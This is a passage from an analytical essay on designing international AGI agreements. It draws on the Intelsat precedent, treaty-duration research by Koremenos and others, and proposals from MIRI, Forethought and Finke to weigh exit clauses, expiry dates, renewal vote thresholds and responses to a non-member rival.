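Intelsat's members renegotiated roughly on schedule, and the strongest member gave up its majority. This is encouraging, but the United States had needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and it expected its lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States would be less willing to make the same trade if it expected its dominance to grow. A country whose lead in AGI kept growing might refuse to renegotiate, so its earlier promise would be no more credible than the rising state's promise in Fearon's model. To try to prevent this, Forethought proposes placing half the computing power outside the United States and giving every founding member access to kill switches for the project's data centres.

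The permanent agreements also weakened Intelsat's monopoly. The interim terms had ruled out separate regional systems, but the 1973 terms included a procedure for allowing them. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Rich countries no longer had much reason to support it, and after the Cold War the United States no longer had the motive of winning over developing countries. Its members privatised it in 2001.

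Intelsat lasted 37 years as an intergovernmental body, but its exclusive position began to erode after less than nine years. That did little harm in satellite communications, where customers gained from competition. A monopoly matters more to an AGI project, because the lack of close rivals would let it slow down when a model looked dangerous. If the project's members renegotiated as Intelsat's did, it could survive for decades after losing most of its value for safety.

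### Why states want a way out

An exit clause insures a state against an agreement going badly, which can persuade it to sign but also makes the agreement fragile. Suppose a state expects to gain 10 a year from an AI agreement if events go well and lose 30 a year if they go badly, which has a 30% chance of happening. A permanent commitment has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 a year, so the state refuses to sign. If it can leave as soon as it learns that events have gone badly, the expected value rises to about 7, so it signs. But if two such states face independent risks, the chance that both stay is only 49%.

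Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested this idea on a random sample of international agreements. States were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were more uncertain about its effects and more averse to risk. In a sample she studied later, only about 6% of agreements had no end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause. The NPT, with its initial 25-year term, fits her theory. Her later book, *The Continent of International Law*, notes that states were still negotiating the treaty's duration six years after talks began.

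A fixed term also gives members time to learn who gains from an agreement. Koremenos's model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* implies that renegotiation is less attractive when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because members then learn less from experience. This could be a serious problem for AI, since after five years without a catastrophe, members might still not know whether their limit had prevented one.

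These studies explain which clauses states choose, but not whether the clauses make agreements last. Data on lifespans cannot easily settle that question, because an agreement that expired on schedule may look the same as one that failed. For instance, Nyarko's comparison of treaties with executive agreements did not adjust for how long each agreement was meant to last.

A mathematical model in Rosendorff and Milner's *The optimal design of international trade institutions* suggests that escape clauses make cooperation more durable. An escape clause lets a state break a rule temporarily without leaving the agreement, if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. Escape clauses suit tariffs because a government can raise them during a crisis and lower them afterwards. But a state that suspended a limit on AI training for six months could keep the resulting model for good. An escape clause in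 an AI agreement would therefore have to restrict what the state did with the model, for example by keeping it under joint control.

### What an end date does

One argument for permanent agreements is that an expiry date affects how parties behave before it arrives. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing, and that everyone who wants it to end knows when to lobby. If developers' computing power doubled every year during a five-year limit on training, they would have 32 times as much at the end. They could use all of it in one training run the day after the limit expired, and competition would resume with much larger jumps in training scale than before.

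States may still be tempted to leave a permanent agreement. The United States left both the ABM and INF treaties, which had unlimited duration. But permanence means that someone has to act to end the agreement and take the blame for it, which has helped the NPT since it was extended indefinitely in 1995.

The argument against permanent rules is that today's drafters know very little. Most rules written in 2023 ignored inference compute, and a treaty from that year could have made the same mistake permanent. This argument resembles Jefferson's objection to perpetual constitutions, and the worry about expiry dates resembles Madison's reply. With AI, though, ending a limit too soon could be harder to correct than making it too strict. If a limit is too strict, the benefits of AI arrive late, but members can still relax it. If it ends too soon, the result could be a catastrophe that no later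 agreement would reverse. This favours a long-lived limit for anyone who thinks the danger is substantial, but only weakly if the limit does little to reduce that danger.

### Entrenching only a few clauses

As a middle position, a treaty could entrench a few clauses, such as the duty of approval and the amendment procedure, and leave the technical details open, as suggested earlier for an AI charter. It would also need permanent rules on exit and inspectors' access, but members could keep revising their vote shares and the conditions for relaxing limits. MIRI's draft is already close to this, because a technical body can change many definitions and thresholds unless the Executive Council vetoes the change.

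The result depends heavily on what happens when members disagree at a review. Suppose an agreement has five members, and each has an independent 80% chance of wanting it to continue.

| Rule at each review | Chance of surviving one review | Chance of surviving four |
|---|---|---|
| Continues only if all five agree | 33% | 1% |
| Continues if at least three agree | 94% | 79% |
| Ends only if at least four agree | 99.3% | 97% |
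| Ends only if all five agree | 99.97% | 99.9% |

Real members would influence one another, and a member that lost the vote could still leave. Even so, the difference between the first two rows shows how much the effect of a time limit depends on the vote needed to renew it. Finke suggests that a subset of the members could be allowed to accept the new conditions if unanimity seems unlikely. Letting a majority extend the agreement would probably do more to make it last than changing the term from five years to ten.

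If members failed to agree after five years, the threshold could double each year instead of disappearing. Developers would have less to gain by stockpiling chips for a single date, and both supporters and opponents of the limit would have a reason to keep negotiating. The duty to obtain approval would remain permanent but cover fewer models as the threshold rose.

The middle position is still open to the objection that even its few permanent clauses could be wrong. Stating the core duty in terms of danger, while leaving the measure of danger open, reduces that risk but gives more power to whoever chooses the measure. Some governments would not accept even a short list of permanent duties without an exit clause, so drafters would still have to choose a notice period.

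### A rival outside the agreement

Suppose that, five years after an agreement takes effect, a country outside it gets enough chips to match the largest training runs its members are allowed. It starts building a data centre that will open in four months.

Under MIRI's draft, members could not respond to the outside country by training larger models. They would try to cut off its chip supply, then impose sanctions, and might finally sabotage or bomb the data centre. A member that wanted to race instead would have to wait until eight months after the data centre opened, and by then it should have given up its own chips. The agreement would hold if the coalition could stop the outside country, but attacking a country with nuclear weapons could start a major war. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that somebody builds superintelligence despite the agreement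 against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Under Finke's terms, the outsider would appear just as the members were deciding whether to extend the agreement, and any member that feared being overtaken would have a strong reason to refuse. If the agreement had already been extended, a member could give notice on the day construction began and leave when the data centre opened. If its intelligence services took two months to notice the building work, it could not leave until two months after the data centre opened. These terms protect members from falling behind, but the departure of one large member would probably lead the others to resume the race too.

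Forethought's project would still be developing AI, so its members would have less reason to leave. If an outside country agreed to stop training models above 10²⁷ FLOP, the project could offer it a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise to respect its sovereignty. If the country refused, the members would exclude it from trade in AI. But a country close to building AGI itself might not care about being excluded, and the project would then lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for caution.

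An agreement with only a few permanent clauses could let two-thirds of the members raise the threshold for all members. They could then stay ahead of the outsider without leaving the agreement, and inspectors would keep their access. But if the outsider doubled the size of its training runs every six months, the threshold would have to rise at the same rate, and the members would be racing the outsider, though still under inspection. Developers that wanted a higher threshold would also have a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress, so the members should require evidence that inspectors can check, such as chip purchases and power use.
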